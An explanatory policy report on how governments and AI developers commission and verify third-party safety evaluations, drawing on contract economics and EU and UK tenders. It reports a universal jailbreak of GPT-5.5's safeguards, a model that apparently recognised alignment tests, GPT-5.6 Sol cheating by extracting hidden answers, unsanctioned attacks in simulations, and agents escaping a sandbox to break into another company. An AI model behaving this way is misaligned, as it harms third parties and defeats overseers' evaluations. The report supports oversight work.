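# How governments and AI developers obtain and verify third-party AI safety evaluations

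## What is being commissioned, and from whom

A third-party AI safety evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of its safeguards, by an organisation outside the company that trained the model (the developer). The evaluator, which may be a nonprofit, a firm, a university group or a government institute, designs or runs the tests and reports on them. The public buyer is the government body that wants the results and pays for or contributes to them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside checks on developers, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

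An evaluation establishes less than people tend to assume. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines it as a single test or measurement, and uses "assessment" for a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) requires more of an audit, which must verify the developer's own safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. An evaluation also does not certify that a system is safe. In October 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too new for anyone to give confident assurance of safety. The developers and evaluators who spoke to NPR two years later still called the science far from sufficient.

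### Three things a test can be about

Most established methods measure capability, meaning what a model can do if someone tries hard to get it to. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reported on whether Anthropic's new model could attack computer networks. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

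A test of behaviour measures what a model tends to do without being asked. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in a post listed under *Updates on AISI's work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

The last thing an evaluation can cover is the developer's own protections: the filters, monitors and refusals around the model, and the company's internal safety practices. When the institute's experts attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5, they found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reports this result in its own playbook.

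A buyer has to say which of these it wants, because a result about one is weak evidence about the others. A capability test run with the safeguards on, for example, partly measures refusals. Behaviour is the hardest to evaluate, and the playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should do it. A completed attack proves that the model can carry out that attack, but a behaviour test may find nothing simply because the model recognised the test. Apollo Research, which specialises in this kind of testing, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but Apollo found signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples.

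### Why this is an odd thing to buy

The US government crash-tests cars and publishes the data, and carmakers can do little to stop it because anyone can buy their cars. An unreleased AI model, however, is held on its developer's servers, and when a government commissions an evaluation, the developer is usually not a party to the contract. A ministry could sign a sound contract with an excellent evaluator and still receive no evaluation because the developer refused access.

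Developers can limit evaluators' access or do without them altogether, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that waits for the release can pay for access like any customer, but it gets the model with the safeguards on, and too late to influence the release. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their files and, in principle, test them without the developer's permission.

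### One evaluation from question to decision

METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR dealt directly with OpenAI, without a public buyer, but a government would have to commission the same steps.

A commissioned evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause which harm, and how. METR was concerned about loss of control and asked whether the model could fully automate AI research, and so reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. For other threats, a government may know more than anyone else involved. The AI Security Institute points out that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about hostile actors and specific paths to harm, which a private evaluator won't have.

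The evaluator then designs a test that bears on the question. METR used its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, a set of software tasks for estimating the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. At this step, only the evaluator knows the tasks and their answers. It has to guard them because tasks that leak into training data are no longer a valid test, and the AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests. The institute also writes and reviews its experiments and a draft of the report before it receives the model. It plans a light automated round of one to two weeks including the report, a standard round whose tests take another week or two, and a deep round of several weeks. It uses the findings from each round to decide whether to run the next.

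The next question is access, about which the developer knows nearly everything and the other parties very little. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is generous by the field's standards, though the AI Security Institute would add the ability to train the model further and regular talks with the developer's engineers. Time is often scarcer than these kinds of access. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that before GPT-5's release in 2025, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was between two and three weeks. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days with GPT-6 Astra and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators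 have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Once the evaluator has access, it turns to elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. This can involve better prompts, further training, bypassing safeguards, or building a "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry after a mistake. It also means spending money on computing. In one of the UK institute's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and OpenAI notes that performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score obtained this way is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The developer's engineers usually know best how to get more out of their model, and a public buyer who sees only the score can't tell whether a low result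 reflects the model's ability or poor elicitation.

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR graded cheating. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three estimates and said that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. If it had published only the first, readers without the transcripts could not have known how much the result depended on the grading rule.

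Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve the report. METR says the review was informally understood to cover only confidentiality and intellectual property, and that METR changed no conclusions in response. It also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The developer and the evaluator therefore both know what a report leaves out, but the evaluator may be unable to disclose it, and the public buyer may not know that anything is missing.

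The last step is a decision. METR judged that the model did not reach the Critical level. It based this judgement largely on the long-run trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, because its own measurement was too unreliable to support the conclusion. The decision to release the model was OpenAI's. Governments mostly make other kinds of decisions. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) recounts that Anthropic had already declared Mythos Preview too powerful for general release. The AI Security Institute used its results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs.

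### How a government gets one, and why developers want them too

A government has four ways to obtain an evaluation:

- It can test in-house, as the UK did with Mythos Preview, so that public buyer and evaluator are the same body.
- It can buy an evaluation under a procurement contract, normally after a public tender.
- It can form a partnership, in which the parties pool access, staff, computing power or test designs and nobody sells a finished product.
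- It can pass a law that obliges developers to accept outside tests or audits.

A developer can refuse an evaluation unless a law requires it. The UK institute, despite its staff and standing, describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

Developers mostly agree to outside evaluations, and they also commission them themselves. One reason OpenAI gives is to protect against "self-confirmation", the risk that a team testing its own product finds what it hoped to find. Outsiders also bring knowledge that a software company lacks, for instance in biology or from the intelligence services. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes between checking whether the developer's own assessment was sound and testing the same safety claim by different methods.

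An outside report also makes a company more believable, which is a less scientific reason to commission one. How much more believable should depend on who picked the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected. That is overstated, because the UK institute chooses its own tests, but it also needs the companies' consent for access.

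### From voluntary testing to public demand

The UK's institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute, has been building its testing team since November 2023 and had begun testing models before release by February 2024. The US set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American access agreements, which let the US institute test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In November 2024 the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

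Both institutes then dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes CAISI's mission as focused on competitiveness and foreign threats. CAISI's tasks still included voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators.

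Until 2026, these evaluations were a specialist concern. In July of that year, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and broken into the systems of at least one other company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the episode in detail. Admissions of similar incidents followed, including one from an evaluator, UK AISI. During a cyber test there, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions, some of them against real people and organisations, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute knew of no real-world harm. It had given the agents live internet access to make the test realistic and, by OpenAI's account, had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.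 Good elicitation requires this kind of realism, so commissioning a dangerous-capability test carries some risk that the test itself will cause harm.

By mid-September, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) listed state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals for outside assessment. Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate it with access like an employee's. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outsiders to get deep access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes this to political pressure, and California sued OpenAI the same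 week.

The American government's own evaluator has not grown to match. It now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. The Associated Press reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, and has no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

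## Choosing between a purchase contract and a partnership

A government that has others do some of its testing must decide how much of the work to specify in writing beforehand. A purchase contract specifies most of it, while partners settle many details as they go. The economics of this choice comes from research on prisons, schools and rubbish collection, which a government can provide with its own employees or buy from a firm.

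The central idea is the incomplete contract, which can't specify in advance everything the buyer cares about in terms a court could enforce. By default, the owner of the asset, such as a prison building, decides whatever the contract leaves open. Economists call this power a residual control right. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, argues that ownership matters only because contracts are incomplete. If a government could write everything it wanted into an enforceable contract, it could get the same service from a firm as from its own staff.

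A public buyer might, for example, tell an evaluator to run 200 specified tests and report the scores, or it might ask the evaluator to find dangerous behaviour that nobody has listed.

### Cutting costs without breaking the contract

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a prison manager who can make two kinds of effort. Effort *e* to cut running costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* to improve the service adds *β(i)* after costs. The contract is too vague to rule out either kind of effort. After subtracting the effort itself, society's gain is −*b(e)* + *c(e)* + *β(i)* − *e* − *i*.

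A private contractor keeps all the savings from cutting costs and bears none of the resulting loss in quality. It gets only half the value of an improvement, because the government must agree to pay for it and the model's assumption is that the two sides split the gain. The contractor therefore maximises *c(e)* + ½*β(i)* − *e* − *i*, and so cuts costs too much and improves the service too little. A public employee needs permission for either kind of change and maximises (*λ*/2)[−*b(e)* + *c(e)* + *β(i)*] − *e* − *i*, where *λ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the employee is to replace. The employee takes lost quality into account but has little incentive to cut costs or improve the service.

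In this model the contractor is always cheaper, but its quality can be better or worse. The government should use its own staff when the lost quality nearly cancels the savings, provided that improvements matter little or its employees are hard to replace. It should buy from a contractor when cost-cutting does little harm. Hart and colleagues argue that governments should buy weapons because they can specify how a weapon must perform and because inventive suppliers are valuable.

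Prison services are harder to specify in a contract. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, but most of them required a written policy on some matter without saying what the policy should be. ESMOR's contract to run a detention centre in New Jersey specified the types of workers it was supposed to hire, but ESMOR staffed the centre with people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Hart and colleagues admit that they had no systematic evidence on quality, only a few reports like this one. Some economists also deny that the incompleteness of contracts supports any general conclusion about who should run a public service.

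The 200 tests resemble the weapons, and the open-ended search resembles the prison, as the table shows.

| | Run these 200 tests and report the scores | Find dangerous behaviour nobody has listed |
|---|---|---|
| What a contract can fix | The model version, the tests, attempts per test, the computing budget, the grading rule, the deadline, and delivery of every transcript | Staff hours, named experts, the computing budget, the areas to search, and a log of everything the team tried |
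| What it can't fix | How hard the team works on its software tools, whether anyone reads the strange transcripts, and how the team judges cases the grading rule didn't foresee | How good the team's ideas are, when it gives up on a lead, and whether "we found nothing" means a safe model or a poor search |

Even the 200 tests need a careful contract. An evaluator that pays for computing out of a fixed price has a reason to stop early, when more computing could reveal more of what the model can do. The buyer should set the computing budget in the contract or pay for computing separately. It also has to decide in advance how to grade cheating, because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that choice.

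The search fits the model less well. Good ideas are very valuable in the search, which favours an outside contractor, but cutting corners is also very harmful, which favours the government's own staff. Hart and colleagues found the same combination in health care and declined to rank the options.

One of their assumptions also matters more here than it did for prisons. They assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves, while conceding that it could, and in a safety evaluation it easily could. A team might save a few thousand pounds by trying fewer ways to elicit a dangerous capability, and a government might then wrongly conclude from its report that a dangerous model is safe. If we drop the assumption, the right amount of such cost-cutting is zero. The employee who needs permission does none, while the contractor does as much as before. This is a strong argument against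 a fixed price for any work whose quality the buyer can't specify.

### Paying for what the buyer can measure

A buyer who offers bonuses to solve this problem can make it worse, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their opening example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who may stop encouraging curiosity and teaching writing in order to drill the skills in the test.

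Their proof uses a builder renovating a house, who divides time between finishing punctually, which the owner can measure, and taking care over details, which the owner can't. They assume that a job done without any care is worth nothing, that the builder doesn't mind working up to some limit, and that an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder spends every hour on punctuality, so the renovation is finished on time but is worthless. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the hours as the owner wishes. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the owner can measure punctuality perfectly.

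For an evaluator doing both of our tasks under one contract, a bonus for completed tests would draw staff away from the search. A bounty for each dangerous behaviour would reward whatever the contract counts as a finding, and a team might collect twenty shallow tricks while leaving one deep problem alone. A fixed fee avoids this, but it relies on people who will search properly without a reward for results. A nonprofit whose staff worry about the danger may be such a supplier. (How to pay evaluators without buying a favourable result is a separate problem.)

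Motivation also affects who should own the tests. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government versus private ownership of public goods*, conclude that when contracts are incomplete, the party that values a public good more should own it. On that reasoning, a committed nonprofit could be a better owner of a test suite than a ministry with little interest in using it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. A public buyer could award a fixed-price contract for the 200 tests and arrange the search separately. However, this split has a drawback if the tasks help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results allow for this case, in which rewarding the measured task does less harm or even some good. Routine testing does help a search. METR, for example, caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden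 answers during a standard set of software tasks. If the buyer splits the work, the search team should therefore receive every transcript from the tests.

### Should the designer of the tests also run them?

Hart asks the equivalent question about buildings, and calls an arrangement a public-private partnership if one private contractor both builds and operates the facility. That is still a purchase, unlike the partnerships in this report, where the parties do the work jointly.

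In his model, the builder can make two kinds of investment. A better design makes the prison more pleasant and cheaper to run. A false economy makes it cheaper to run but worse, such as replacing guards with an electric fence that the government did not have in mind. A builder that only builds gets a fixed price and bears none of the running costs, so it makes neither investment. A builder that also operates the prison makes both because it keeps the savings. The government should therefore use separate contracts if it can specify the building well but not the service, and a single contract if the reverse is true.

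In an evaluation, the test suite corresponds to the building, and running the tests corresponds to the service. The suite of 200 tests already exists and the buyer can inspect it, so the buyer loses little by using a separate contract to have it run. The buyer can also have a different evaluator run the same suite next year. A firm paid a single price to design and run the suite would have a reason to choose tests that are cheap to run, such as multiple-choice questions instead of long tasks that use tools.

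Designing a search can't be separated from running it, because testers base each new test on the result of the last one. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that eliciting a capability by hand can take repeated work on one model, and that a reader may need to know how the evaluators developed a test to interpret its result. A buyer therefore has to contract for the design and the running together, although it can specify neither well. The sensible response is to reduce the team's incentive to skimp on the work, either by paying for time and computing as the team uses them or by sending the government's own staff to work alongside it.

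### Where the comparison with prisons breaks down

In the prison model, the government and the contractor control the prison between them. In an AI evaluation, they control the tests, the software, the transcripts and the report, but the developer controls the model, which is the most important asset. The 1997 paper is entirely about the choice between public staff and a contractor, and that choice doesn't change who controls the model.

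This gives the developer what economists call hold-up power, meaning it can refuse to continue or demand better terms once the others have committed themselves. Hart and colleagues use this idea to explain why governments should not privatise foreign policy. Policy changes constantly, and a private foreign ministry could charge for every change. A search for unlisted dangers also changes constantly, as the team asks for another week, a version of the model without filters, or a log that nobody had thought to request. The developer has to agree to each of these requests.

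The best economic argument for a partnership is that the developer signs it. But the developer keeps control over everything the agreement doesn't mention, so the buyer has to write the access terms as carefully as it would a purchase contract.

The model also assumes that both sides can see the quality of the service, even though neither could prove it in court. Everyone can see a prison riot, but the report of a poor search may read just like the report of a good one. The prison model relies on renegotiation to get improvements made, and a buyer who can't see the quality doesn't know which improvements to pay for. A second advantage of a partnership is that government staff who sit with the testers can see how hard they looked, provided the staff understand what they are watching. Checking the work of a team that nobody watched is expensive, and that cost belongs in the comparison from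 the start.

Finally, the prison contractor has only one possible customer, whereas evaluators often work for developers too, or hope to. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on continued demand from developers may lean towards favourable assessments. An evaluator could have this incentive even when a ministry is paying for the work.

### The legal forms

Purchases and partnerships commonly take one of five legal forms, two of which exist only in American law. The table shows the usual terms of each form in the United States. The parties can change many of these terms, and buyers in other countries should check their own rules.

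| Form | Does money pass? | Who owns the results? | Who may publish? | How does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | Yes, the buyer pays a price | The contract decides; by default the federal government gets wide rights to use data produced for it | The contract decides; the buyer can reserve a right of approval | On delivery or expiry; the federal government can also end it early for its own convenience and pay for work done |
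| Grant | Yes, to support work with a public purpose | Normally the recipient, while the government keeps a right to use them | Normally the recipient | At the end of the award, or earlier if the recipient breaks its terms |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | A federal laboratory gives staff, equipment and facilities but no money; its partner may pay | Normally each side owns what its own staff invent, and the government keeps a right to use the partner's inventions | The agreement decides; the partner's trade secrets stay confidential | On expiry, or after whatever notice the agreement requires |
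| "Other transaction" agreement | Usually, and the parties may share the costs | Negotiable | Negotiable | Negotiable |
| Memorandum of understanding | Normally not | Normally each side keeps its own | As the parties promise, usually without a court to enforce it | Normally either side can walk away |

A grant is the wrong form for a ministry that needs a particular report by June. American agencies give grants to support others' work and must use a procurement contract when the main purpose is to acquire something for the government's own use. A grant is better suited to an open-ended search, if the funder can accept an answer to a slightly different question from the one it asked.

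A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) can suit joint testing with a developer, since each side contributes its own resources. But the developer may also pay, in which case it would be funding a test of its own product. A memorandum of understanding is quick to sign but weak if the parties disagree. A document's name alone doesn't determine whether it is binding, so a buyer that needs an enforceable promise of access should state in the text that the promise is binding.

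Congress has allowed certain agencies to use "other transactions", which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, argues for using them in defence. He surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and interviewed some of them about the Department of Defense as a customer. They found it attractive despite its contracting practices, and they preferred agreements that were quick, negotiable and open to revision over ones with fixed requirements. These findings are evidence about what attracts suppliers, which matters in a field of a few dozen evaluators, but not about whether the government gets better work. Negotiable terms also favour the side with more bargaining power, which is rarely the government when it negotiates with a developer.

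CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI show both the benefits and the risks of flexibility. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support testing in classified environments, and developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. A government would have trouble securing either through a standard purchase. But CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect new political directives. MeriTalk identifies the earlier agreements as those of August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI, so their terms had lasted less than two years. NIST didn't announce the new agreements' legal form, who owns the results, who may publish them or how either side can leave, all of which a government would need to know to copy the arrangement.

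Many buyers will need both a contract or grant for the evaluator and an access agreement with the developer. These can conflict. If the evaluator promises the buyer a full public report but the developer has a contractual right to remove certain information before publication, the evaluator will have to break one agreement or the other. The buyer should settle the developer's terms before signing with the evaluator.

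### Which evaluations should a government develop itself?

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop an AI evaluation. A government institute can develop it alone, develop it jointly with contracted experts, fund outsiders to develop it independently, or leave it to the AI developers. They suggest first asking which of these parties can do the work, considering expertise, secrecy, access and money, and then comparing the capable ones on speed, independence and whether a public body could tell if the evaluation didn't work.

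Their clearest case for in-house work is testing whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The test may need classified information and deep access to the model, and a mistake could do enormous harm. The objection to in-house work is its cost. An institute that does everything itself also leaves outside evaluators without work to learn from, and the authors worry that it becomes a single point of failure if its budget falls. CAISI's small budget makes this a real concern in the United States. In-house testing also depends on the government wanting to hear bad news. NIST describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact within the US government, and that role gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

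Joint development brings in specialists and can still use classified material. Its drawbacks, according to Thurnherr and colleagues, are that it takes effort to coordinate and uses the institute's resources. I would add that it can make criticism harder.

 Once the leading specialists have helped to write a test, few people remain who could judge it from outside.

The paper recommends grants to outsiders for two of its three cases, a study of whether a model helps novices towards a biological weapon using unclassified information and a set of cyber-misuse tests that need only ordinary access to the model. The threats in both cases are uncertain, so several teams with different ideas are worth more than one. However, the funder gives up some quality control and may receive interesting research instead of the test it needed. Some of the paper's authors work for Apollo Research and SecureBio,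 evaluators that could receive such grants. The cyber example doesn't consider what happens if a test gets out of control. After the incidents of 2026, a government should ask whether a small grantee can contain the agents it is testing.

Developers have the most expertise and the best access, and their work costs the public least, but they also gain from a favourable result. Thurnherr and colleagues would still require them to develop some evaluations in both of those cases, provided that others can verify them.

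This division of labour can change as methods mature. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI systems more secure. Partnerships between government and private laboratories came sixth for importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) came second for cost-effectiveness. The ranking covers security only, and three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and, as the paper discloses, could profit from the recommendations. Still, a good specification lets a government buy work that it could previously only do jointly, so a partnership that produces one makes the next evaluation easier to purchase.

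### Questions for a public buyer

1. Can the buyer specify the output? A practical check is to imagine the cheapest work that would satisfy the draft contract. If the buyer would be content with that, it can buy at a fixed price. If not, it should pay for time and computing, take part in the work, or use its own staff.

2. Does the test need secret information? Often only part of it does. A government can write the classified threat model itself and buy the rest. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against overestimating the need for security clearances, since much of the work on biological risk can do without them.

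3. Can more than one supplier do it? Competition helps most when the buyer can judge quality. Hart and colleagues note that patients often can't tell when a hospital has skimped on care, and so they don't leave. If there is only one capable evaluator, the buyer should secure the right to reuse the tests and transcripts, so that it can change supplier later.

4. Will the developer cooperate? If it will, the buyer needs the access terms in writing before it commits money to an evaluator. If it won't, a purchase contract can still cover a released model or one with open weights. Testing an unreleased model then depends on a law that compels access.

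5. How fast will the test go out of date? A suite that will serve for several generations of models is worth buying and owning. For a test tied to one release, the agreement has to exist before the model does, because access may last only days and no government can run a tender in that time. A standing agreement, under which the buyer can call on staff and computing at short notice, suits such a test better than a new contract for each model.

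## Buying evaluations by public tender

In a public tender, a government announces what it wants to buy, invites competing bids and chooses a winner by criteria it set in advance. Governments normally have to buy expensive services, including AI evaluations, this way. Two buyers have published enough about their purchases for outsiders to follow the process from start to finish. One is the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The other is the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes the AI Security Institute.

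The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, subtitled "Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), seeks contractors to help the AI Office monitor compliance and assess the risks that general-purpose models pose across the EU. The tender is worth €9,080,000 in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission divided the work into six lots, and bidders could compete for any one of them.

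| Lot | Value | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.8 million | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
| 2 | €2 million | Cyberattacks |
| 3 | €1.8 million | Loss of control over models that act autonomously or deceive people |
| 4 | €1.2 million | Harmful manipulation of people |
| 5 | €1.2 million | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and damage to democracy |
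| 6 | €1.08 million | Software and methods for testing models that act as agents |

The Commission announced the tender at the start of May 2025, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The call opened in July, with bids due on 25 August, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

Lot 1 went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February 2026 in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), which names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The consultancy Technopolis won the lot on sociotechnical risks, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Its first meeting with the Commission was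 in January 2026 and the work is due to end in late 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). Work therefore started about six months after the call opened and about eight months after the first notice.

### Writing the specification

The specification describes what the supplier must deliver. The Commission asks for much the same six things in each of the first five lots, though the amount of each varies:

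- workshops with the AI Office that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds
- new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission"
- existing public evaluations, fitted into the same framework
- a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments
- complex evaluations on demand, such as red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help
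- regular briefings on new models, incidents, mitigations and elicitation techniques

This list doesn't specify what the new tests will contain, which the contractor and the AI Office decide in the workshops after signing. The Commission is buying the detailed specification from the same supplier that will carry it out. This is reasonable for work that nobody can fully describe in advance, but it lets the contractor steer the workshops towards tests it already has. SecureBio (2026) describes part of its job as fitting its established evaluations, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework. Using an existing test saves time and may be the right decision, but the AI Office still needs someone in the workshops who knows enough biology to argue for a different one.

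DSIT has published much vaguer descriptions. In *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the notice for a £5 million contract, it asks for "high quality research and evaluations that will support key decision-makers". Almost any work could meet that description. The contract itself may be stricter, but outsiders can't tell what the public should expect for its money.

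A tender for chemistry and biology tests comes closer to a usable specification. *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, an excerpt of the notice on the procurement site Stotles, lists three deliverables: support for calibrating automated graders, support for a human uplift study, and evaluations of compliance, which presumably test whether models go along with harmful requests. Calibrating a grader means checking that the software that marks a model's answers agrees with human experts. A buyer can require this by setting a minimum rate of agreement on a sample of answers. "Support" for an uplift study is harder to enforce, because it could mean anything from answering a few emails to recruiting 200 participants. The buyer should instead list the tasks and the number of staff days for each.

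Asking for a number of evaluations makes a specification precise, but it gives the supplier a reason to neglect quality and produce many easy tests. In October 2024, the institute set up a fund for outside evaluations to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). A buyer would do better to name the decisions it can't yet make and ask for tests that would inform them.

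A specification can also go out of date before the supplier delivers. The European Commission announced its lots in May 2025, and the work runs to the end of 2028. In its guidance on the AI Act, the Commission describes developments in AI agents as recent and fast-moving, calls its regulatory thinking on them preliminary, and cites the tender's lot on agents as part of its response. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in about six months into the contracts, and the Commission's notice includes no task for containing agents during a test.

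The Commission can use the on-demand evaluations and regular briefings for problems that nobody foresaw, which gives it some protection against an outdated specification. DSIT has protected itself by buying for a few months at a time. A buyer can detect an outdated specification by running each new test, as soon as it arrives, on the best publicly available models. If those models already get nearly everything right, the test can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. Another sign would be the AI Office spending its on-demand budget in the first year because the planned tests no longer cover what it needs to know.

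### Dividing the work into lots

Dividing the tender into lots lets specialists compete. A biosecurity nonprofit could not credibly bid to test for cyberattack, manipulation and discrimination risks as well, so a single €9 million contract would probably have gone to a large consultancy that subcontracted the technical work. Instead, the Commission has a direct contract with a consortium of specialists for CBRN risks. If one contractor fails, the others can also carry on.

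The division also spreads the money thinly. Lot 1 pays €1.8 million over three years, or €600,000 a year, to six organisations that are supposed to cover four kinds of weapon. In 2023 the British government paid one firm, Trail of Bits, £406,100 for months 2 and 3 of a project on AI and cyberattacks, according to the contract's title. The comparison is rough because the work is different, but €600,000 a year is unlikely to pay for many uplift studies with real participants as well as the lot's other work.

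Some dangers span more than one lot. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, would fall under both cyber offence (Lot 2) and loss of control (Lot 3), and two contractors could each leave such a case to the other. DSIT put cyber and autonomous capabilities into one contract, which avoids this gap but requires a single supplier to do more.

The Lot 6 contractor provides the software for complex tests with agents, and the other five contractors write tests that may need to run on it. If all of them start at the same time, the test writers have to begin before the software exists. The warning sign is a test that works on its author's computers but not on the Commission's, with each contractor blaming the other. The Commission can prevent this by setting a common file format early and making one named official responsible for making sure the parts work together.

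### Finding bidders

The British notices show how few suppliers there were when governments started buying evaluations. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) records that the taskforce that later became the institute hired Trail of Bits in September 2023, without a competition, to develop cyber evaluations. A DSIT notice (2024) records the purchase of "tool-enabled bio evals" from FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation. These are presumably tests in which the model can use scientific software. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) covers a similar award to Pattern Labs. DSIT justified each award by saying that, for "technical reasons", only that supplier could do the work.

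From late 2024 the department also paid firms to find evaluators for it. Smarter Society administered the fund for outside evaluations, and the consultancy Capgemini became a "Strategic Business Partner" that was to bring in a series of partners to develop tests (DSIT, 2025). In July 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, won the £5 million cyber and autonomy contract. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), a notice from that October, records a purchase of about £64,000 from SaferAI, which was to review the institute's own methods of assessing risk.

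| Notice and date of award | Supplier | Value | Bids | Procedure | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
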